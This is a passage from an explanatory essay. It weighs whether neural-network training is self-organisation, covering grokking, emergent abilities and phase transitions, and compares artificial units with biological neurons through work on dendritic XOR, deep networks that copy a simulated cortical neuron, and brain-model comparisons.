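The weights usually start at random values, and nobody writes the final weights or the features and circuits they form. A feature is a property of the input that part of the network responds to, and a circuit is a group of connected units that carry out a step of a calculation.

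Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers later found that the network's internal activity represented the state of the board, which it had never been shown. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as suggestive but incomplete evidence of emergence. Another study described the internal model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used the board representation to predict moves.

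### Order that forms during training

Researchers have also looked for collective changes in the whole network. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, trained three-layer networks to recognise the MNIST handwritten digits. They measured the correlation between the activity of each pair of units and drew a link between the two if it exceeded a threshold.

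The first correlations appeared within about 10 training steps. By about step 100 the links had joined the units into one extensive structure, which had shrunk and become more compact by step 200,000. The average loss fell from above 2.22 to below 0.4 before step 100 and declined slowly and unevenly afterwards. At the end, the number of links per unit followed a power law over a limited range, so a few units had very many links and most had few.

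Liu and Wang explain the power law in the weights by positive feedback. A strong weight makes the activity of the two units it connects more alike, which tends to produce a larger gradient for that weight and so strengthens it further. Their simple model, in which some connections change at random and strong ones grow stronger, reproduced the power law. This is the best part of their case for self-organisation, since such feedback could create a few dominant connections without anyone selecting them.

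They also compare the expansion and contraction with childhood, when the density of synapses in the brain peaks and then falls. The comparison is loose, because training removed correlations between units but no connections. The contraction also faded in larger networks, which were most highly connected at the end of training. As with the avalanches in nanowires, a power law alone is weak evidence of how a system works.

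Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change during training in a transformer with 3.6 million weights. They trained it from five random starting points to predict the next character in about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. At intervals they had it generate text, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

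The loss declined smoothly, but the generated text changed markedly around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the data). The average length of a correct word rose from about 1.5 characters to about 2.5. The variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply. In the generated text, "y" was replaced by "yo" and then by "you".

Hong and Hong consider this a real reorganisation because several measures changed together, but all of them depend on an all-or-nothing judgement of whether a word is correct. One measure is the variance of the number of correct words in a window of 21 words, divided by the mean. Over training, this ratio fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and did the opposite for incorrect ones, which they take as a sign of growing order. But if each word were correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio would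 be 1 − p. It would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 as the share of correct words rose from 10 to 90 per cent, even though correct words still occurred at random. The network did learn to spell during this period, but these statistics do not show that it went through a phase transition.

### Sudden change in a very simple network

Even a real jump would not show that a special organising principle was at work. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) found sudden changes in networks whose units only add up weighted inputs, and derived exact equations for those changes.

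One of their networks learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, such as whether each can move, fly or swim. The data contain several distinctions. The one between animals and plants is the strongest, because it accounts for more of the properties than the finer ones between birds and fish or between trees and flowers. Saxe and colleagues give each distinction a strength s, which they calculate from the data. If the weights start very small, each distinction develops much like the chain of two weights above, with s in place of the correct output. Let a be the amount of the distinction that the network has learned, which starts at a₀ and ends at s. Then

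τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where t is time and τ is a constant that is smaller when the learning rate is higher. The rate of learning depends on both how much the network has already learned and how much remains. This is also the standard equation for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. The network has learned half of the distinction when

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, this gives about 1.9τ for a distinction of strength 2 and 6.2τ for one of strength 0.5. The table also shows a network with a single layer of weights, which learns all distinctions at nearly the same rate.

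| Time | Two layers, s = 2 | Two layers, s = 0.5 | One layer, any s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 3% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 2τ | 60% | 1.5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 99% | 4% | 95% |
| 5τ | 100% | 23% | 99% |
| 7τ | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| 9τ | 100% | 94% | 100% |

With two layers, the stronger distinction takes 1.35τ to reach 10 per cent and then only another 1.1τ to reach 90 per cent. If a₀ were a thousand times smaller, the halfway point would come at 3.6τ instead of 1.9τ, but the rise from 10 to 90 per cent would still take 1.1τ, so it would look more sudden. The delay occurs because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, so neither layer can change quickly while the weights in both are small.

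The order of learning can also produce temporary mistakes. Once the network has learned to separate animals from plants, but not yet birds from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly strengthens for a while and then weakens. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who believe that worms have bones.

These results both support and weaken the comparison with self-organisation. The network forms a category of animals that nobody programmed, much as the transistor circuit corrected its errors in an order that nobody chose. But the strengths of the distinctions in the data determine the order in which the network learns them, and the ordinary rule of gradient descent explains why it learns them suddenly.

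### Grokking

*Grokking* is a more puzzling kind of sudden change, in which a network begins to succeed on new examples long after it has learned its training examples perfectly. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock). The networks got every training example right while still doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, their accuracy on new examples rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

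Part of the explanation is that the network's internal structure changes more gradually than its accuracy. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), networks that have grokked contain "Fourier circuits", which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that such circuits strengthened gradually during training.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking can occur in linear regression, which has no layers of units. It requires more weights than training examples, as well as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the paper's simplest case, the correct answer is always zero. Gradient descent soon fits the training examples by adjusting the combinations of weights that affect them. This leaves the other combinations at their random starting values, which cause errors on new inputs.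 Only weight decay can remove these errors, by multiplying those combinations by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay.

If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.001, the leftover weights shrink by one part in 10,000 at each step, and the squared error they cause falls to 1 per cent of its starting value after about 23,000 steps. With λ = 0.01 this takes 2,300 steps, and a small enough λ can make the delay arbitrarily long. The decline is steady, but researchers usually plot grokking on a logarithmic time axis, which makes it look like a long wait followed by a sudden drop.

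Xu, Vardi and Safran found that the delay in small nonlinear networks depended on the training settings in a similar way. Weight decay does not explain every case, because some networks grok without it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) identifies several influences on whether and when grokking occurs, including the starting weights and the number of examples relative to the number of input dimensions. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that there is still no unified explanation.

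Grokking shows that a network can develop a general method after it has fitted its training data. In the best-understood cases, however, the trainer's settings control when this happens. The training data also determine which method works, because every correct answer in the modular addition task follows from the rule that the network eventually learns.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if large models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. If abilities appear this way, they might seem to support the idea of a critical mass.

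Krakauer and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of measure creates many of these jumps. An answer usually counts as correct only if every part is correct. Suppose each answer has four digits and the model gets each digit right independently of the others. Its accuracy on single digits is then the fourth root of its accuracy on whole answers.

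| Weights in the model | Whole answers correct | Single digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

When answers are scored by digits, the smaller models already show much of the ability, and the largest one no longer seems to have gained it suddenly. The last jump also looks large partly because the largest model is more than 13 times the size of the next largest. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the trends became smooth.

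Some jumps remain, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have since found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in networks' internal representations. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) traced some jumps to chance. They trained models of the same size from different random starting points and found that on some tasks, the models either did well or failed, with few in between. The probability of doing well rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

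In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated what changes inside a model at such a moment. They used published language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten models of each size trained from different random starts. One test showed the model the numbers from 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and asked for the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned to answer 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do so, but at different points in training. Larger models usually learned earlier.

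The probability that a model gave to the correct answer stayed very low, then jumped between two saved versions usually 1,000 steps apart. A model's attention heads determine which earlier parts of the text it draws on at each position. At the same point as the jump, some heads began to draw on the previous number or the matching place in the first sequence. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the missing ability. This is better evidence of an internal change than a curve of test scores, because it identifies a part of the network that contributed to the jump.

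Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with 16 random input bits and 16 output bits. Each output bit depended on whether an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model learned which three inputs determined another output. When the researchers steered the model's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The jumps therefore came from the difficulty of finding the relevant inputs. Size helped because larger models found the patterns earlier and more reliably, not because a new ability appears automatically once there are enough parts.

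Krakauer and colleagues think that both sides of the dispute pay too much attention to sudden improvement. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, but nobody would call the result emergent. Their stricter definition of emergence requires a shorter description of the network, which a smooth improvement could permit and a sudden one might not. A few of the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found largely explain one ability without reference to every weight, which is a step towards such a description but not yet a simpler theory of the whole model.

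### The objective comes from outside

The strongest argument against calling training self-organisation is that people choose what the network should do. If the experimenters had labelled the MNIST images only as odd or even, the same network, trained on the same images with the same update rule, would have learned to separate odd digits from even ones. The labels and the loss are a plan for the network's behaviour, but they don't specify how the network achieves it.

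Training lowers a loss, but that does not rule out self-organisation, because physical systems also lower a quantity as they become ordered. A crystal, for example, forms as its molecules settle into an arrangement with lower energy. But unlike the energy of the molecules, the loss is something people choose to get the behaviour they want.

Neural network training also differs from self-organisation in the information each part receives. Each molecule responds to its neighbours. In the chain of two weights, the change in w₁ is η × w₂ × (2 − w₁w₂), which depends on the other weight and on the error at the output. The first unit has access to neither, so backpropagation supplies both by sending error signals backwards through the network. This difference applies to the usual way of training but not to all learning from an objective, since the transistor circuit reduces its error without such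 signals.

In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) combined a local rule with gradient descent and found that the two worked against each other. Their network had nine hidden layers (those between input and output) and received MNIST images. The local rule strengthened some of a unit's incoming weights if the unit's activity varied less from image to image than a fixed target, and weakened them if it varied more. The rule used no labels or error information.

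When this rule acted alone, networks with very weak or very strong starting weights all reached nearly the same critical state. Activity stayed at about the same strength from layer to layer, and small disturbances stayed about the same size. The result for activity follows almost directly from the rule, because Vock and Meisel set every unit's target to the average variation of the input images. The result for disturbances is less obvious and is a better example of a collective state produced by local changes.

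However, the critical state did not enable the network to recognise digits. Gradient descent did, but it pushed the network away from criticality, into a regime where disturbances grow. When the experimenters applied both methods in turn, a stronger local rule kept the network closer to criticality but made it less accurate. The most accurate network used gradient descent alone. On average, the two methods changed the weights in slightly opposite directions. Vock and Meisel had earlier found that successful modern networks tend to be close to criticality, so a different local rule might help. But this experiment shows that the order produced by a local rule can conflict with performance on a task, even in the same network.

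Training data are another outside source of order. A network trained on human text receives words, grammar, arguments and worked examples that people have already organised. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more of the world's structure is already in language, the weaker the case for emergence, because training may simply copy that structure into the weights. Children also learn from what other people have organised, so this doesn't completely separate networks from brains.

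### Learning language without an objective

*Objective-Free Local Learning and Emergent Language Structure in Thinking Machines* (Eugenio, 2025) describes a system that learns patterns of letters without a loss function or backpropagation. It uses Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the units it joins are active together. Here, one unit represents a letter and the other the string of letters before it.

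Eugenio illustrates the method with the words "dogs", "cats" and "frog". The system first stores the eight pairs of neighbouring letters in these words, then the six groups of three, and finally the three whole words. It stores a longer string only after storing all the shorter strings that string contains. To predict the next letter, it adds up the strengths of the connections from every stored string that matches the end of the text.

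The system can then complete a word from a fragment, such as "ats" from "at". It can also detect the end of a word, because no stored string continues past that point. It accepts "frog" as a complete word but rates "s" as the most likely addition, because it has learned "ogs" from "dogs".

In a larger example, Eugenio used 100 English and Spanish personal names, deleted the longer stored strings and let the system grow new ones. When only the longest strings were missing, the new words were close to the original names. As Eugenio deleted more of the shorter strings, the words looked less like English or Spanish. After deleting everything, Eugenio grew a vocabulary from random letters. Its words, such as "yjjfqi", were limited in length, and some letter patterns were much more common than others, as in human languages.

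Eugenio also describes a process called replay, in which the system starts from a random letter, completes a word and links the whole word to a new unit. In a small example, two raised fingers activate the unit for "two", which then produces the word's letters.

These are examples of learning without an objective, but they are far from language use. The random words mean nothing, and Eugenio does not test the system on sentences or questions. People also supply more structure than "objective-free" might suggest. They present words one at a time or with gaps, which gives the system the boundaries it later recognises. The rule about shorter strings restricts what words can look like, which causes much of the resemblance to human vocabulary.

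The method would also be hard to scale up because its storage needs grow with the square of the number of stored strings, although replay can divide this memory into smaller parts. Eugenio suggests that progress may require "evolutionary strategies" that favour designs able to capture longer patterns. This would bring back an objective, because someone would have to decide that longer patterns count as success.

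### Which parts of the definition training meets

Training produces order across the whole network. The category of animals, the method for modular addition and the ability to continue a repeated sequence each depend on many weights that developed together.

Training only partly meets the requirement that order arise from local interactions. Each unit responds only to the signals it receives when the network processes an input. In backpropagation, however, the program adjusts each weight according to an error it calculates at the network's output, using a loss function that is not part of any unit.

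Whether the order in a trained network arises without an outside plan depends on which order one means, as it did in Gershenson and Heylighen's four-state system. Someone who studies how a network adds numbers can reasonably say that its circuits organised themselves, because the trainers didn't plan them. But the trainers did plan for the network to give correct sums, and chose the loss and the examples for that purpose.

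Language models fall between these cases. The first stage of their training rewards only predicting the next token. But human text contains translations and sums, and a model that can produce them predicts such text better. The objective therefore rewards translation and addition indirectly, even if nobody thought of them when choosing it.

Training a neural network leaves less to chance than assembling a nanowire network, because engineers also fix the pattern of connections. Yet training has produced far more capable systems, which suggests that learning effectively from rich data matters more for intelligence than having an unplanned physical structure. Training is good evidence that a machine can acquire complicated internal mechanisms that nobody designed, but not that it would acquire useful ones without an objective and suitable data.

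## The artificial unit compared with the biological neuron

Artificial units began as a simplified model of the neuron. How much the model leaves out matters because neurons may be too complex for the brain to serve as proof that simple parts can add up to a mind.

### The unit and what it cannot compute

An artificial unit computes

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The xᵢ are the unit's inputs and the wᵢ are their weights. The bias b shifts the level at which the unit responds, and f is the fixed function that turns the sum into the output y.

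Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed an early form of this model in 1943. Their neuron output 1 if the sum of its inputs reached a threshold and 0 otherwise, so such neurons could be arranged to carry out logic. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which learned its weights from examples. Most networks today replace the threshold with a graded function, often one that returns the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Jones and Kording note in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (2020) that the modern unit otherwise still follows the 1943 design.

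A threshold unit with two inputs and both weights set to 1 computes OR if b is −0.5 and AND if b is −1.5. No weights and bias will make it compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. XOR then requires:

- for inputs 0 and 0: b ≤ 0
- for inputs 1 and 0: w₁ + b > 0
- for inputs 0 and 1: w₂ + b > 0
- for inputs 1 and 1: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

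Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero. Therefore w₁ + w₂ + b is positive, which contradicts the last condition.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limit famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding a second layer removes it. If one unit computes OR and another computes AND, a third can compute XOR from their outputs, using weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5.

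The proof also assumes that a larger sum never lowers the output. A single unit that responded only to sums between 0.5 and 1.5 could compute XOR with both weights set to 1.

### A signal's path through a cortical neuron

The pyramidal neuron is the main excitatory cell of the cortex. When a spike travels down another neuron's axon to a synapse, the axon releases a chemical, usually glutamate, which opens channels in the pyramidal neuron and lets current in.

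The formula represents transmission across a synapse as one multiplication, wᵢxᵢ. A real synapse is less reliable, since a spike sometimes releases no glutamate. One neuron also tends to contact another in several places. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, cites counts of about three to eight contacts between connected pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex. These contacts lie at different distances from the cell body, so one spike can reach it as several voltage pulses of different lengths. In Beniaguev's simplified model, a neuron with such contacts could learn about three times as many precisely timed responses as one without them.

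Over 90 per cent of a principal neuron's synapses are on its dendrites, according to *Drawing Inspiration from Biological Dendrites to Empower Artificial Neural Networks* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2021). A voltage change shrinks and spreads out in time as it travels along a dendrite, so its effect depends on where it started. The order in which synapses become active therefore matters too. If they activate one after another from the tip of a branch inwards, the distant signals start earlier and overlap more with the near ones at the cell body, which produces a stronger response than the opposite order. The artificial unit's formula adds up its inputs at a single moment, so it cannot distinguish the two orders unless someone supplies the earlier inputs separately.

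Inhibition also differs from a negative weight. Many inhibitory synapses open channels that carry almost no current when the cell is at rest, but that let other currents leak away. In a simple model, the steady rise in voltage at such a spot is

V = E × g_e / (g_leak + g_e + g_i)

where g_e, g_i and g_leak are the conductances of the excitatory channels, the inhibitory channels and the resting membrane, and E is the voltage towards which excitation pulls. If E is 60 millivolts above rest and each conductance is 1 when active, excitation alone raises the voltage by 30 millivolts. Adding inhibition reduces this to 20, but inhibition alone changes nothing. A negative weight would lower the sum by the same amount whether or not the excitatory input was active. Because inhibition of this kind acts mainly on nearby currents, it can also silence one branch and leave another almost unaffected.

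Dendrites can produce spikes of their own. According to Chavlis and Poirazi, sodium spikes last 1 to 2 milliseconds, calcium spikes a few tens of milliseconds and NMDA spikes 50 to 150 milliseconds. Two inputs to one branch can together trigger such a spike and produce a much larger response than the same inputs would on separate branches. The artificial unit's formula gives the same sum for both arrangements.

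NMDA spikes take their name from NMDA receptors, which are channels that open for glutamate. At the resting voltage, magnesium ions block most of them, and a rise in voltage drives the magnesium out. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a standard equation for the share of the conductance that is free of the block:

G = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077V) / 3.57)

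where V is the voltage across the membrane in millivolts. It gives these values:

| Membrane voltage (millivolts) | Share of NMDA conductance available |
|---|---|
| −75 (rest) | 1% |
| −40 | 14% |
| −20 | 43% |
| 0 | 78% |

The current through these channels raises the voltage, which unblocks more of them. A synapse can therefore have a small effect when its neighbours are quiet and a large effect if they were active in the last few tens of milliseconds. The formula could describe this only if each weight depended on the other inputs and on the recent past.

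A neuron fires an all-or-nothing spike once the voltage near the start of its axon reaches the threshold, whereas the artificial unit's output, y, is usually a graded number. People often interpret y as a firing rate, the number of spikes per second, which discards the timing of single spikes. The neuron's spike also travels back into the dendrites, where it can affect how synapses change.

Substances such as dopamine and acetylcholine act more slowly and more widely. They can alter the excitability of many neurons for seconds or longer, which is like changing f, b and many of the weights while the network is in use. In most artificial networks, these stay fixed once training ends.

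### XOR in human dendrites

The XOR proof does not apply to a component whose response weakens when its input is too strong. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found this behaviour in human neurons. The tissue came from operations on patients with epilepsy, according to the review *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials*, and slices from tumour patients showed the same behaviour.

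The team recorded from the cell body and from the apical dendrite, the long branch that rises towards the surface of the cortex. Current injected into the dendrite triggered a previously unknown kind of calcium spike. The spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to produce them, and shrank as the current increased.

The XOR result comes from a computer model based on these recordings. In the model, either of two groups of synapses could trigger calcium spikes in the apical dendrite, but both together could not. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) add that other parts of the modelled cell behaved like different logic gates. The outermost and lowest dendrites needed inputs to coincide, as in AND, while the cell body fired if at least one dendritic input reached threshold, as in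 OR.

Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, describe the model as simplified and say it shows what dendrites can do "in principle". They leave open whether the calcium spikes are unique to humans and how an intact brain would use them. Human dendrites are difficult to compare with those of rodents because human samples are rare and come from patients who differ in age, illness and medication.

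Li and colleagues tested whether the effect would persist with irregular input like that in a living brain. They simulated human neurons with two groups of synapses and activated each synapse at random times. In their model, a calcium spike has its full strength if it starts at the threshold of −36 millivolts, about 60 per cent if it starts at −30, and about 25 per cent if it starts at −20. When both groups were active, their steady input held the dendrite at a high voltage, so the calcium spikes nearly disappeared. The high voltage also spread to the cell body and stopped it from firing. They ran each of six conditions 20 times with different random timings, and the complete XOR pattern appeared at least 18 times in each condition.

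The XOR response never appeared when all the synapses were active at the same instant, because the voltage then fell back too quickly. Each group of synapses also had to be strong enough on its own to make the cell fire, and the two together strong enough to silence it. In one test, 140 synapses made the cell fire when each was active 10 times a second, but silenced it at 40 times a second. A neuron of this kind would compute XOR over one range of inputs and something else outside it, unlike a fixed logic gate. Nobody has yet demonstrated the full pattern in a living cell.

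### A network trained to predict one neuron

XOR takes only two inputs, while a cortical neuron receives thousands. To measure how complex a neuron's whole response is, Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to copy it. Their paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), is the first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis.

The neuron they copied was a computer model, which Segev and other colleagues had built earlier from the shape and electrical properties of a layer 5 pyramidal cell of a rat. The model divides the cell into many small compartments, with a dozen types of ion channel in the dendrites, and solves equations for the voltage in each. The team fed it random excitatory and inhibitory spikes, equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active about once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second. The cell fired about once a second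 on average. The team used more than 200 hours of this simulated activity as training data.

The copying network received the same input spikes. The team trained it by backpropagation to predict, for every millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire. It was a temporal convolutional network, which has no internal memory and works from a record of recent input, here the last 153 milliseconds.

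They measured how well the network predicted spikes by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher spike rating to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which the cell did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table compares the copy of the full cell with copies of two simpler targets.

| Simulated neuron | Hidden layers | Units per layer | Input history | AUC | Voltage variance explained |
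|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integrate-and-fire model | 1 | 1 | 80 ms | 0.997 | 79.8% |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 | 128 | 43 ms | 0.9913 | 95.0% |
| Full layer 5 cell | 7 | 128 | 153 ms | 0.9911 | 94.6% |

An integrate-and-fire model adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when the total reaches a threshold. One artificial unit could predict the model's spikes, so the method does not make everything it is applied to look complicated.

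The team then trained 137 networks of different sizes on the layer 5 cell, with and without NMDA receptors, and counted an AUC of at least 0.9910 as a good fit. A good fit to the full cell required five to eight layers. Without NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough, even though the team had increased the input to keep the cell firing at the same average rate. Restricting the synapses to fewer parts of the dendritic tree also made the cell easier to copy. The complexity therefore came largely from NMDA receptors spread over many separate branches.

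The weights suggest one reason. In the network that copied the cell without NMDA receptors, the weights for synapses on the most distant dendrites were close to zero, so the network made almost no use of those synapses in predicting when the cell would fire. Those synapses did affect the predictions when the cell had the receptors.

An AUC of 0.991 can still allow many false spikes, because the cell fires in only about one millisecond in a thousand. A network that wrongly predicted a spike in just 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds would produce about two false spikes for each real one. The copy did generalise well, predicting the cell's response to clustered and synchronised inputs that it had not met in training.

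The network was trained to reproduce a biophysical model of a neuron, so it can only be as accurate as that model is about real neurons. Living neurons also have chemical modulation and synapses that change, which the network did not have to reproduce.

### Whether one neuron equals a deep network

Beniaguev and colleagues called the depth of their network an upper bound, because they had tried only two kinds of network and a smaller one might exist. They also suggested that the bound might be fairly tight. Many people drew a stronger conclusion from this work, that one neuron is equivalent to a deep network.

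Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, fitted the same data with fewer adjustable values, using a model with an internal memory. Their ELM neuron contains memory units, each holding a number that fades at its own rate. A unit with a time constant of 25 milliseconds keeps 96 per cent of its value after one millisecond and 37 per cent after 25. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates the memory based on its current contents and the synaptic input. A second version first adds up the inputs that lie close together on a dendritic branch.

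| Model | Adjustable values needed for an AUC of about 0.991 |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10,000,000 |
| LSTM, an older type of network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 |

A network without memory has to work out the state of the cell afresh each time from its record of recent input. That record contains 195,534 values, covering 1,278 input channels over 153 milliseconds. A model with memory can carry the state forward, as a real neuron does through its voltage and chemical concentrations.

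A network's depth depends partly on how it is described. The ELM neuron applies the same hidden layer every millisecond, so over 153 milliseconds it performs 153 updates in sequence. Someone could draw this as a very deep network whose layers all share one set of weights. The figure of five to eight layers describes how much depth one kind of network needs to imitate the cell, and is no reason to expect that many layers inside the cell.

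Even the ELM model of a biological neuron is more complex than an artificial unit, which passes a weighted sum through a fixed function and has no memory units or hidden layer. Spieler and colleagues needed between 10 and 20 memory units for an accurate fit, and the fit became much worse when they removed the hidden layer.

The version with branches worked well even though it treats each branch as a plain sum of its inputs. This seems to conflict with the evidence that a branch is sensitive to the order of its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues had trained a small network on a single mouse-neuron branch with nine synapses, and it predicted the peak voltage for different orders of activation with a correlation of 0.99. But such orderly sequences are very rare in random input, so a model can score well on random data and still miss their effect. How simple a model can be therefore depends on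 the inputs used to test it.

*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a model that also uses a shallow network. The model keeps the ordinary equations for the cell body, and a neural network of two or three layers supplies the currents from the dendrites. It closely matched the voltage of a detailed model of a hippocampal pyramidal cell, which a model of the cell body alone could not do. Beniaguev and colleagues used a different cell and different data, so the numbers of layers are not directly comparable.

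Depth may still be useful for ranking neurons. Shapira and colleagues describe a study in which convolutional networks copied simulated human and rat neurons from the same layers of the cortex. At every depth tested, the copies of the human neuron were less accurate. This is reasonable evidence that the simulated human neuron is harder for convolutional networks to copy, though another kind of network might give a different ranking.

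How hard something is to predict is also a poor measure of how useful it is. Predicting the eddies in a mountain stream would take a large network, but the eddies do not solve any problem. Spieler and colleagues make the related point that neurons do not have to reproduce another neuron's output.

Jones and Kording tested usefulness more directly with a network shaped like a dendritic tree. Each unit combined only two signals, and the tree narrowed from 1,024 inputs, one for each pixel of an image, to a single output. They trained it to distinguish handwritten threes from fives.

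| Classifier | Images correct |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 87.5% |
| One tree | 92.2% |
| 32 trees that receive the same inputs | 96.4% |
| Ordinary two-layer network of similar size to the 32 trees | 97.0% |

The single tree beat the linear classifier on six of seven sets of images and did about as well on the other, so a branching structure with a nonlinear function at each junction can improve classification. But Jones and Kording adjusted every junction by backpropagation, and it is unclear how far a real dendrite can adjust its own. Beniaguev and colleagues note that learning in a neuron happens mainly at the synapses, which correspond to the first layer of the copying network. The cell's physical properties largely fix the later layers. A neuron that takes seven layers to copy therefore may not be able to learn everything a seven-layer network can.

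Spieler and colleagues trained larger versions of the ELM neuron, with 150 memory units, to decide whether a path connects two dots in an image that arrives one pixel at a time, about 16,000 pixels in all. The model was right 77 per cent of the time, while a standard transformer failed to learn the task. These versions were much larger than needed to fit the data from the simulated neuron, and they too learned by backpropagation. Spieler and colleagues warn readers not to draw conclusions from these models about what a single living neuron can learn.

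### The dispute over the analogy

Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, call perceptrons "dramatic oversimplifications of real neurons". They cite the XOR-like dendrites and the five to eight layers used to copy a neuron. Their summary overstates the evidence, because it describes the copied cell as human when it came from a rat and omits the much smaller models that fit the same data. The basic criticism is still right, because the perceptron formula leaves out the position of a synapse, the order of inputs and the state of the cell, all of which affect when a cortical neuron fires.

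People who defend the unit as an abstraction can accept this. Chavlis and Poirazi, who want artificial networks to adopt more features of dendrites, point out that networks of simple units can perform the same nonlinear computations. In their view, the advantage of dendrites is that they save energy and space. A brain that used several cells for a task one cell could do would use more energy on spikes and wiring, and cell bodies take up far more room than dendrites. When they wrote in 2021, networks with dendrite-like parts had not beaten the best ordinary networks in accuracy, although some made fewer errors than ordinary networks with the same number of weights.

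The copying experiments support this defence. The network that reproduced the layer 5 cell consisted entirely of the simple units that critics object to. It needed many of them, so comparing the number of units in a machine with the number of neurons in a brain can be very misleading. But the experiments are encouraging evidence that simple parts can do what neurons do, provided that someone chooses the wiring and trains the parts to do it.

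A different defence is that a whole network might represent the world much as a brain does, even if no unit resembles a neuron. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of people's brain activity as they read or listened to language. They gave the models the same text and fitted a linear formula to predict the brain activity from each model's internal activity. The best models predicted nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variance (the part that is not noise) in responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain activity better.

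Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues challenged these scores in 2024. The earlier tests had split recordings into training and test moments at random, so many test moments fell right beside training moments. Brain activity changes slowly, and a trivial feature that captured only closeness in time predicted it better than the language models did. When Feghhi and colleagues instead put each whole stretch of a recording into either the training set or the test set, the match between the model GPT-2 XL and one of the main datasets came largely from the length and position of sentences and the meanings of single words. Only a small remainder depended on how the model represents words in context.

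Even a sound match between a network's activity and brain recordings would be weak evidence that its units resemble single neurons. Many of the recordings came from brain scanners, in which each measurement combines the activity of a hundred thousand or more neurons. Two systems could match at that scale even if they were built from very different parts.

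## How networks are trained and how brains learn

A brain and an artificial network might learn to compute the same thing in different ways. Almost all large artificial networks learn by backpropagation, but neuroscientists have long doubted that brains could. Still, when an animal makes a mistake, something has to determine which of its synapses should change and in which direction. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

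### One update by hand

Consider a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies x by a weight w₁ and passes the product s through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives an activity h between 0 and 1. The output is y = w₂h, where w₂ is a second weight. If the correct output is t, the error is t − y, and the loss is half its square.

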